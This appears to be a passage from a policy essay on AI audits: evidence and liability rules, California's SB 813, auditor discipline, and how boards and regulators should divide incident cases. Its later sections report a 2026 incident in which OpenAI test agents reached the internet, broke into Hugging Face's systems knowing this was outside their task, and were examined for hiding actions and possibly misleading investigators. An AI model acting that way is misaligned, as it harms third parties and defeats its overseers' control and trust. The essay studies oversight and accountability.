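The report is less useful for proving that the test never happened. Under the hearsay rule, courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. The rule doesn't stop the patient from using the report to show that managers received a warning. To prove that the test never happened, she would need the auditor's testimony, the original log or an exception to the rule, such as the one for routine business records. An auditor in Illinois might make a poor witness, because the developer can restrict note-taking there.

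The NTSB's accident reports are kept out of damages suits by law, but no such rule covers AI audits. A developer might try to keep its audit confidential by hiring the auditor through its lawyers. Capital One, an American bank, tried this with an outside report on its 2019 data breach, but a judge ordered it to hand the report over because the bank would have commissioned similar work anyway. It would be even harder to claim confidentiality for an audit that a statute requires every year.

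A clean report lets the developer argue that it hired a competent outsider and had no reason to suspect a problem. The strength of that argument depends on what the auditor checked. Following common practice doesn't prove reasonable care. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm, although most tug companies didn't supply the radios that would have warned their crews. A developer that bought the same shallow audit as its rivals could be held liable for the same reason.

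### Three legal effects of one clean audit

A complete defense defeats the claim if the developer proves a particular fact, such as that the model held a valid certificate on the day of the injury. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes a fact, such as that the developer took reasonable care, until the other side produces enough evidence against it. If the audit is only admissible, the jury hears about it and decides how much weight to give it.

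The difference matters most when the patient has a strong case. Her lawyers might find the copied result and an email in which an engineer admits that nobody ran the test. A complete defense could make that evidence worthless, but the evidence would probably overcome a presumption. If the audit were only admissible as evidence, the clean report might hurt the developer, because the jury would learn that the company had given its auditor a false record.

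| Effect of the clean audit | The patient finds the copied result | The patient can show only that the model caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct | She loses unless the copying counts as intentional misconduct | She loses |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The case probably goes to a jury | The judge probably ends the case |
| Admissible evidence | The case probably goes to a jury, which hears about the audit | The judge may still end the case, because she has no proof of carelessness |

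A presumption of care gives a developer only limited help against a negligence claim, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It would help mainly early in a case, before the plaintiff's lawyers have seen the company's files. It would also do little against a claim that the model was a defective product, because a manufacturer can be liable for some defects even if it was careful.

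### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of SB 813, the California law on designating auditors, dates from March 2025. It would have given a developer a complete defense if, at the time of the injury, the model was certified by a private certifier designated by the attorney general. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield".

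The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described the result as near-total immunity for both the developer of a certified system and the companies that use it. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the developer liable.

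Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 1 version, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. An injured person could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. According to Plural Policy (2025), the committee held the bill on May 23, so the May 1 version did not advance.

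The bill returned in January 2026 with no provision on liability. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, includes the amendments that introduced the liability wording, which the legislature later changed slightly. Under the enacted text, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from an AI system.

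### What an audit now does for a California developer

In California, a developer can cite an audit in its defense, and a court should treat it as relevant. The audit does not block a lawsuit, create a presumption of care or change who has to prove what. In the invented case, the developer could tell the jury that an auditor had reviewed its controls, and the patient could reply that the auditor saw a copied result.

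The clause doesn't favor either side. Mondaq describes its exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is plausible for a thorough audit with a good result. But the clause covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor concluded, so a patient could rely on the clause too. The report's contents would still have to satisfy the hearsay rule.

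Two late wording changes loosened the clause. The July version referred to an audit performed "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words, so a developer could argue that an audit of its company-wide controls counts even if the auditor never examined the model that attacked the hospital. The July version also required a standard that the state had *published*, while the final one requires a standard *identified* under the law. The state agency must identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, but the law doesn't make clear whether every standard it considers would qualify. The clause also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO.

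The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The agency had until 2028 to publish the criteria, but the governor's September order moved the deadline to May 1, 2027. Developers can't be sure which audits will qualify until the agency publishes them. An audit that falls outside the clause may still be admissible under ordinary rules of evidence, so the clause probably changes less than developers might hope. The law also doesn't make a developer liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

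### Whether a clean audit should be a shield

When audits are voluntary, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against one. An auditor may record a weakness that nobody outside the company would otherwise have discovered, and a plaintiff may later read that record to a jury. A shield offsets that risk. It also lets developers know in advance what they must do, rather than leaving a jury to decide what was reasonable after the harm. The findings in the 2025 bill, as CalMatters reproduces them, also state that lower litigation risk encourages investment.

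Trade groups gave this argument only limited support. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the first version of the bill even though it contained the shield, partly because they found the criteria vague and wanted more industry involvement. But when the bill returned without the shield, TechNet complained that it lacked clear incentives, according to *SB 813* (2026), a floor analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee. That suggests companies wanted some reward, though not necessarily one as large as the shield.

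The main objection is that a developer would choose and pay the firm whose opinion determines whether an injured stranger gets compensation. That person would have had no part in the audit and no chance to question the auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Companies using a certified model would have a reason not to look for dangers, because they would lose the defense only for intentional misconduct. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, said it was one of the few organizations likely to qualify as a certifier, so it had an interest in making certificates valuable.

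Supporters could reply that a better-designed shield would deal with the worst cases. One model is the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law that limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product, and the seller must carry insurance. A seller that deceived the department also loses the strongest protection. A similar exception would remove the developer's shield in the case of the copied test result, but it wouldn't help a patient injured after an honest but shallow audit.

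The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that audited companies don't need special protection from liability, because a company can already tell a court that it followed sound safety standards. The group is right about the law, but a company deciding whether to pay for an audit may want a more certain benefit. A legislature wouldn't need to offer one if it required audits, as Illinois does. If it keeps audits voluntary, it could protect developers from punitive damages when they promptly fix the problems an auditor finds, while still letting an injured patient recover the cost of her care.

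### When outsiders can sue the auditor

The patient might also sue the auditor, especially if the developer can't pay. The developer, as the client, can sue for breach of contract or professional negligence, though a court would be unlikely to help a company that gave its auditor a false record. Outsiders like the patient have a harder time winning, and most of the law on their claims comes from accounting.

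In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued the accountants who had certified a New York rubber importer's balance sheet. It showed a net worth of more than $1 million when the importer was insolvent. New York's highest court refused to make the accountants liable to the lender for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed the fraud claim to go to trial, because accountants who certify accounts without genuinely believing them can be liable to people they never dealt with.

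Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. It alleged that the audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The judges held that the auditors had prepared their report to help shareholders supervise the company, and did not owe a duty to someone using it to decide whether to buy shares. California's Supreme Court took a comparable approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), ruling that outsiders can generally sue an auditor for negligent misstatements only if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction.

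Under these rules, a business that reads a published AI audit and then buys the model would usually have no negligence claim against the auditor. It would have a better chance if the auditor had sent it the report to help with that purchase. Auditors should therefore keep a list of the people they write each report for, and customers who intend to rely on a report should ask to be on its list.

All three cases concerned money, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. But she had bought the shoes because of the seal, whereas neither the injured patient nor her hospital read the AI audit, since the agent belonged to a stranger. The patient would have to argue that the auditor had taken on a job meant to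 protect people like her.

Women with PIP breast implants made much the same argument against TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation.

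Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim later that year, but ruled in another case in 2020 that a negligent certifier could be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. So women with the same implants had different prospects depending on where and when they sued. The 2020 German ruling depended on the certifier's role in a law that protects patients. By similar reasoning, an auditor doing work that Illinois requires might be easier to sue than one doing a voluntary review, though no court is bound to extend that reasoning to AI.

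### Who disciplines auditors

A supervisor can act against a bad auditor even when nobody has suffered harm or can afford to sue. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, destroyed documents. The board can fine a firm, bar individual accountants and revoke a firm's registration, which stops it from auditing companies listed in the United States. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million after hundreds of staff shared answers to training exams and the firm misled investigators.

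In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the 23-year-old PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other. Critics expected the SEC to lose experienced inspectors and to put inspections behind its other work. Senators removed the proposal after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that it didn't belong in a budget bill. A similar body for AI auditors could face the same threat. Being separate would let it concentrate on auditors, but a law could protect its funding and staff only until legislators changed that law.

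AI auditors have no equivalent supervisor yet, though even the companies they examine want one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 in which four trade groups wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence. The demand is reasonable, but meeting it would also make auditors more cautious about criticizing those groups' members.

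From 2029, an auditor removed from California's AB 1405 registry will be unable to conduct covered AI audits there. Losing IVO status under SB 813 is a milder penalty, because the firm could continue as an ordinary registered auditor. Grounds for losing it include failing to follow appropriate standards and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence.

The first version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm. The enacted law has no such ground, so the agency would have to show that the auditor did something wrong. This is fairer to a careful auditor whom a developer deceived. But the agency may not learn how an auditor worked unless it inspects audits itself, which SB 813 doesn't require.

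#### The penalty for FTX's auditor

Prager Metis audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 with roughly $8 billion of customers' money missing. The SEC accused the firm of negligence in falsely claiming that its two FTX audits met professional standards. According to the SEC, the firm had not properly understood the risks of FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a trading firm under the same owner. Prager Metis settled in 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations.

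Scholl calls Prager Metis's $745,000 fine insubstantial, and it comes to less than one cent for every $100 missing. But the firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review its procedures and accept limits on taking new audit clients. Those requirements may have cost it more than the fine. It also paid about $1.2 million to settle a separate SEC case over its independence.

In the second case, which is at least as relevant to AI, the SEC alleged that many of Prager Metis's contracts required clients to cover its losses from lawsuits over its work. An auditor with that protection has less reason to be careful and depends more on its client. Laws on AI audits should ban such clauses. FTX was privately held, so the PCAOB's inspections didn't cover its audits. A supervisor for AI auditors should oversee audits of privately held developers too.

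### How liability makes auditors careful or vague

An auditor that might owe the patient $5 million has good reason to ask for the original test log and to turn away a developer that won't provide it. Liability can therefore improve an audit even if no one sues. It works best when the auditor can reduce its risk by doing better work, such as checking that the date in the log matches the release date.

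The auditor can also reduce its risk by writing less, and may soften a finding before the developer asks. A vague sentence about missing paperwork is hard to attack in court but of little use to a board or regulator. British accountants reacted similarly after a Scottish judge in 2002 let a bank's claim against a borrower's auditors proceed. Their professional body advised firms to add a paragraph denying responsibility to anyone except the company's shareholders as a group, and that paragraph is now common in British audit reports.

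Liability can also push an auditor toward leniency if only the developer can sue. A developer might claim that a harsh finding was careless and cost it a product launch. If someone injured because of a careless clean report has no claim, the auditor minimizes its legal risk by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt. Lawmakers who protect auditors from suits over good-faith warnings should therefore also let physically injured people sue over facts that an auditor falsely claimed to have checked.

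Unlimited liability would create a different problem. Many of the organizations with the skills to test frontier models are small, and one large judgment could put them out of business and leave the work to big accounting firms that know less about AI. In Germany, the auditor of a listed company owes that company at most €16 million for ordinary negligence, but there is no limit for gross negligence. With a similar cap and compulsory insurance, an AI auditor would still have money at stake and would be able to pay the patient.

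A required report format can make it harder for auditors to be vague. For each promised test, the auditor could be required to state that the developer ran it, that the developer did not run it, or that the auditor couldn't establish which, and to list the records inspected. An auditor who had seen only a copied result would have to say so, and the developer could not later tell a jury that someone had checked the original.

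## Dividing cases between owners and regulator, and what to do when neither acts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outside investigators reported on the attack less than seven weeks later, but no one had named a body to rule on their findings.

Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may act against their developers' wishes.

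### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the outside analysis. It did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of computing time on its models. The three organizations agreed on terms on July 29, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

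Few outsiders have seen as much of a developer's internal records as the three investigators saw at OpenAI. They spent six days there instead of the planned two, because the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

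Wijk and colleagues could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each set of data. Because there was far too much material for them to read, they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

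OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behavior, a question OpenAI added.

All seven are requests for findings. Nobody asked the investigators whether OpenAI had broken a duty, and the terms excluded the quality of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

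As a result, nobody outside the company checked the facts that matter most to a ruling. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to a cyberattack test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A court would want to test that account against emails and witness testimony.

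METR had asked for a broader investigation than this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it proposed that outsiders trace such behavior to its causes in training and check whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR accepted that this could take months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. This investigation did correct the public account. OpenAI (2026) first said, on July 21, that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

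OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report contained more than a hundred. The investigators kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without marking the removal in the text, and they wrote that it had not. To their credit, they also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgment calls while editing, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission gives any deciding body a good reason to ask for the private version.

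### Who acted, and on what authority

#### Before the reports

OpenAI's managers acted first, using their ordinary control over the company's systems. They began stopping the tests on July 19, locked away the model and delayed training runs. They later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds a rule for the most severe alerts: staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company announced this rule alongside the reports but has said only that the outside work informed its own analysis, so nobody can tell which repairs came from the investigators' findings.

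The board was also involved before the reports came out. In July, OpenAI said that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings. As far as is publicly known, the committee has not ruled on whether anyone broke a company policy, and no manager has lost a job or a bonus over the attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which disclosed its investigation of the industry on September 30, may also have started before the reports. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) dates the start to the summer, while *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) dates it only to "earlier this year". The August reports therefore can't be credited with prompting the investigation, though they may have shaped its questions.

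On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions records of security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The agency would need the marketing materials to show that a company had deceived customers. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26 but had announced no enforcement action by early November.

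The investigation also covers METR. The FTC may only want its records, but an unpaid investigator who has to answer a federal agency's demands may hesitate to volunteer again. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the outside report on Hugging Face, which describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their task. If the FTC rules on the attack, it should explain the difference.

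#### After the reports

The Senate inquiry drew on the outside report. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman on September 9. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 detailed questions and wanted answers by October 1. Hawley quoted the investigators' findings but complained about OpenAI's redactions and about the model the investigators could not question. He accused OpenAI of knowing about the agents' behavior and letting the tests continue, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the investigators had not determined when OpenAI became aware of it.

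Separately, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its own investigation and report.

Senators can hold hearings, and a subcommittee can demand documents, but neither can fine a company or order it to fix anything. What they investigate also depends on elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won a Senate majority in November, so Hawley will presumably lose his chairmanship in January. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, but they may choose other incidents.

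California's attorney general has gone furthest, by asking a judge for a ruling. The state's November 16 suit seeks money and an injunction under its law against unfair business practices, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The complaint's count of about 700 attacking agents matches the outside report's. But the state also obtained evidence of a wider pattern, which the investigators' terms excluded. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports the allegation that OpenAI made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it has admitted.

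By early December, nearly five months after the attack, nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI broke a duty. Some of that time was unavoidable in such a complicated case. But the FTC, the Senate and California each had to work out their own role while OpenAI decided which repairs were sufficient.

### Four ways to divide the cases

Lawmakers could decide in advance whether the owners or the regulator handles a case. They could divide cases by type of breach, by who is harmed or by urgency, or they could let the owners act first and have the regulator take over if they miss a deadline.

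#### By type of breach

The board would handle breaches of company policy, and the regulator would handle breaches of law. This division is easy to explain and fits the powers each body already has. For example, a board can discipline a manager for ignoring a company rule that isn't required by law, but a regulator usually can't.

The division is less clear for safety promises, because skipping one test can break both company policy and a state law that makes the company's safety framework binding. It also leaves dangerous but lawful practices to the board, no matter how many people outside the company they threaten.

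#### By who bears the harm

Owners would decide when the company itself would suffer most of the loss, and the regulator would decide when outsiders would. Owners have good reason to protect their own property. OpenAI's agents also took over part of the company's research systems, and OpenAI doesn't need the threat of a fine to repair those. Hugging Face, an outsider, had no say in OpenAI's precautions.

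The same weaknesses can harm both owners and outsiders, as they did here, so splitting the case would waste time. The regulator should take all of it if outsiders bear a substantial part of the harm. If no harm has happened yet, somebody has to estimate who would suffer it. When a developer skips a cyberattack test, it is sensible to assume that outsiders would, at least if the model can reach other networks.

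#### By urgency

Whoever can stop the danger fastest would act first, and that is nearly always the developer. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but the FTC didn't send its demands until three months later.

The people closest to the controls may not use them, as happened with OpenAI's staff on June 27. They need a default that favors stopping, like the company's new 30-minute rule, and a regulator needs emergency powers in case the company refuses to stop. Urgency should decide only who acts first, so a manager who left a test running should not later rule on whether that was reasonable.

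#### Owners first, with a deadline

The board would have, say, 30 days from the auditor's report to decide and make the repair. The regulator would then take over unless an outsider had confirmed that the repair worked. This goes further than Section 10A, under which the financial regulator receives a report but does not have to decide anything.

The deadline rewards companies that fix problems quickly, and it saves a small regulator from opening a case over every missing log. But a board can spend the 30 days writing a plan instead of fixing the problem, or let evidence disappear. The regulator should therefore receive the report on the first day and be able to order the company to keep its records. A timely repair should reduce the penalty but not erase the breach, because otherwise a company could break the same promise every year and never face a ruling.

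If the 30 days had started on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, they would have ended on August 19. OpenAI had made many changes by then. The security firm CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI check its account of the attack, but no outsider had publicly confirmed that the repairs worked. The case would have passed to a regulator a week before the reports came out.

The four approaches give different answers even in simple cases:

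| Case | Type of breach | Who bears the harm | Urgency | Owners first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer skips a promised test, and nothing has gone wrong yet | Regulator if the law makes the promise binding, otherwise the board | Probably the regulator | Developer closes access at once | Board, then regulator after 30 days |
| A weak safeguard endangers outsiders but breaks no law | Board | Regulator | Developer restricts the model at once | Board, then regulator, if it has power over lawful conduct |
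| Agents break into another company | Regulator | Regulator | Developer stops the agents | Board, then regulator after 30 days |

Combining them would work better than using any one alone. The developer should stop a possible danger immediately, whoever decides the case later. The regulator should take the case from the start if outsiders have suffered or could suffer serious harm, if someone falsified a record, or if directors took part in the breach. The board can decide all other cases, but must do so by a deadline.

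Developers would dispute whether a case belongs to the owners or the regulator. The regulator should provisionally decide this within a few days and be free to return minor cases to the board. A regulator short of staff might return too many, so it should publish how many it returns and why.

### When a worthwhile repair loses money for the owners

Owners might refuse to make a repair that would benefit society, even if they believe everything in the auditor's report. Suppose the repair costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 billion of harm. On average, it prevents $100 million of harm, which is $50 million more than it costs.

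The developer would bear only 20% of the harm, and strangers would bear the rest. The repair would therefore save the developer's owners $20 million on average but cost them $50 million, so they decline to make it.

A penalty for refusing could change their minds. If the regulator enforces it only half the time, the owners expect to pay half of it, and that half has to exceed their $30 million loss. The penalty must therefore be more than $60 million. In general:

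*penalty > (cost of the repair − developer's share of the expected harm) ÷ chance of enforcement*

If the regulator enforced the penalty only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million. Illinois's penalty limits are much too low for either case. The European Union's limit would be high enough for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

Lawmakers could also make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. In this example, owners who bore more than half of the harm would choose the repair without any penalty. That is a good argument for dividing cases by who bears the harm, since owners need less supervision when most of the losses are theirs. But a developer with $3 billion in assets can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, whatever a court orders. Scholl thinks AI companies fail to take the full risk into account partly because nobody can yet predict the technology's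 effects well.

The regulator faces the same uncertainty. The repair is worth its cost to society only if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, and no current test can reliably distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 1% chance. If the true chance were 0.3%, the repair would prevent only $30 million of harm on average, but a developer facing a $100 million penalty enforced half the time would still pay for it. Large penalties therefore require a deciding body that can tell which repairs are worthwhile, and a way for the developer to argue that a particular repair isn't.

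#### What the calculation leaves out

Reputation could make owners more careful. If the disaster would also cost the developer more than $3 billion in lost business, the repair would pay for itself. Such a loss is plausible: Scholl recalls that Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the Enron scandal. Scrutiny can be costly even without a disaster. Infobae reports that Anthropic, in its application to sell shares to the public, warned that the FTC's investigation could bring substantial costs and force changes to its models. But customers can't punish a developer for refusing a repair if they don't know about the refusal.

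Owners may also care about other people's losses. In this example, an owner who valued each dollar of those losses at 38 cents or more would choose the repair. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees are supposed to give such losses some weight, and a founder who controls a company might too.

Competition, by contrast, raises the required penalty. If the repair also delayed a release and cost the developer $40 million in sales, the owners' loss would grow from $30 million to $70 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $140 million.

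The model also assumes that owners decide. But a manager whose bonus depends on the release date might reject a repair that would benefit the owners, who might never know they had a choice. And the model puts a dollar value on deaths, which many people would reject as a basis for deciding whether to make an AI system safe.

### Eight failed audits at the Defense Department

The U.S. Department of Defense failed all eight of its department-wide financial audits between fiscal years 2018 and 2025. Each time, the auditors declined to give an opinion on the accounts because they could not get enough reliable evidence. For example, they could not confirm what equipment the department owned or what it was worth. They reported many of the same weaknesses year after year.

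The audits did some good, which suggests that auditors can help people who want to improve. Early on, they led the Navy to a warehouse in Jacksonville, Florida, holding about $126 million in aircraft parts that were missing from its records. The Marine Corps fixed enough problems to become the first military service to get a clean opinion, for fiscal year 2023.

But Congress, which decides what happens after a failed audit, kept increasing the department's annual budget, which rose by more than $100 billion over the period. Several senators proposed requiring any part of the department that failed its audit to return a small share of its money, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. It passed a law requiring a clean opinion by the end of 2028, ten years after the first failure, with no serious penalty for missing the date.

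Few legislators want to cut military spending because of bad bookkeeping, so the department had little reason to fear cuts. A frontier developer could end up in a similar position if hospitals and the armed forces came to depend on its models, because a regulator would hesitate to shut the models down over a skipped test. Unlike a government department, a developer has owners who can lose money, but in both cases a penalty too drastic to use gives little protection.

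### Making it harder to do nothing

#### A published reply to each finding

Everyone who receives a serious finding and has the power to act on it should have to reply in public within 30 days. This should apply to regulators and attorneys general as well as developers. The reply should accept the finding and give a date for the repair, reject it with reasons, or pass it to a named body that agrees to take it. In the Hugging Face case, this rule would have required OpenAI's board committee to respond to the outside report by late September and the FTC to say whether it was considering the attack.

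England and Wales already use a version of this. If a coroner investigating a death thinks others could die in the same way, the coroner can report the danger to an organization that could reduce it. The organization has 56 days to answer, and the public can usually read both the report and the answer. So many organizations failed to answer that in 2025 the chief coroner began publishing their names.

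That experience suggests that if recipients are only required to reply, some will ignore the requirement and others will send only reassurances. The next auditor should therefore check each promised fix and report which ones the developer made. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the reply can still give the finding's number, the decision and the date.

#### Consequences that take effect by themselves

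Some penalties can take effect on a fixed date unless someone shows that the problem has been fixed. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from properly checking the audit firms of Chinese companies listed in the United States. In 2020, Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors couldn't examine its auditor for three years in a row, and it later cut the period to two years. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the inspectors reported having full access. Other pressures may have helped, but years of negotiation without a deadline had achieved much less.

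An AI law could start with smaller steps. If no outsider has confirmed a repair by day 30, the developer's staff would lose access to the model. From day 60, the developer would have to finish the repair before releasing any new model. These steps would be disruptive enough to get the developer's attention, but the regulator could reverse them within hours, so officials would be less tempted to keep granting extensions.

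An automatic consequence can also punish a developer for an auditor's mistake, and it gives the developer a strong reason to press the auditor to drop the finding. A second auditor should recheck any disputed fact within a week, and a judge should be able to suspend the consequence. Legislators can still postpone the date if it becomes inconvenient, but they would have to do so publicly.

The investigation itself could start automatically. A LessWrong commenter, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter suggested that the law should force companies to accept outside investigators after incidents of a set severity, and to give them the kind of access American air crash investigators have. Unauthorized entry into another organization's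 systems would be a clear trigger. The developer would then have no say over the questions, the dates or the final text.

#### A court that can review a refusal

American judges rarely force a regulator to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against what they considered an unapproved use of the drugs. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court ruled that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. Agencies have limited staff, and judges are badly placed to decide which cases the staff should pursue.

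Congress can overcome that presumption by telling an agency when it must act. Under a federal law on union elections, the Secretary of Labor must sue if an investigation gives probable cause to believe a violation occurred and the other legal conditions are met. A losing candidate challenged the Secretary's refusal to sue over his election. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary had to explain the refusal in writing and that a judge could review whether the explanation was arbitrary.

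An AI law could copy this by requiring the regulator either to open a case whenever an auditor documents a serious breach that the developer has not fixed by the deadline, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Anyone harmed by the breach, such as Hugging Face, could then ask a judge to review those reasons. If they were inadequate, the judge would send them back to the regulator with a new deadline rather than decide the case. The judge's power would be limited, but a regulator that had given in to political pressure would struggle to write a convincing explanation.

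Court review is slow and would take officials away from other investigations. It should therefore cover only serious findings, and the court should have to decide within a few weeks, though that would still be too late for an emergency.

Lawmakers could also let someone else bring the case. Under the Clean Water Act, an affected citizen can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the case in court. Any penalty goes to the U.S. Treasury, though citizens can recover their legal costs. Illinois's AI law has no similar provision for when the attorney general doesn't sue.

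Developers have some reason to fear overreaching suits. A few days before California sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to halt AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, as Sostav reports. A citizen suit tied to one audit finding would be much narrower, because the judge would decide only whether the developer broke the duty described in the report and whether it had made the repair.
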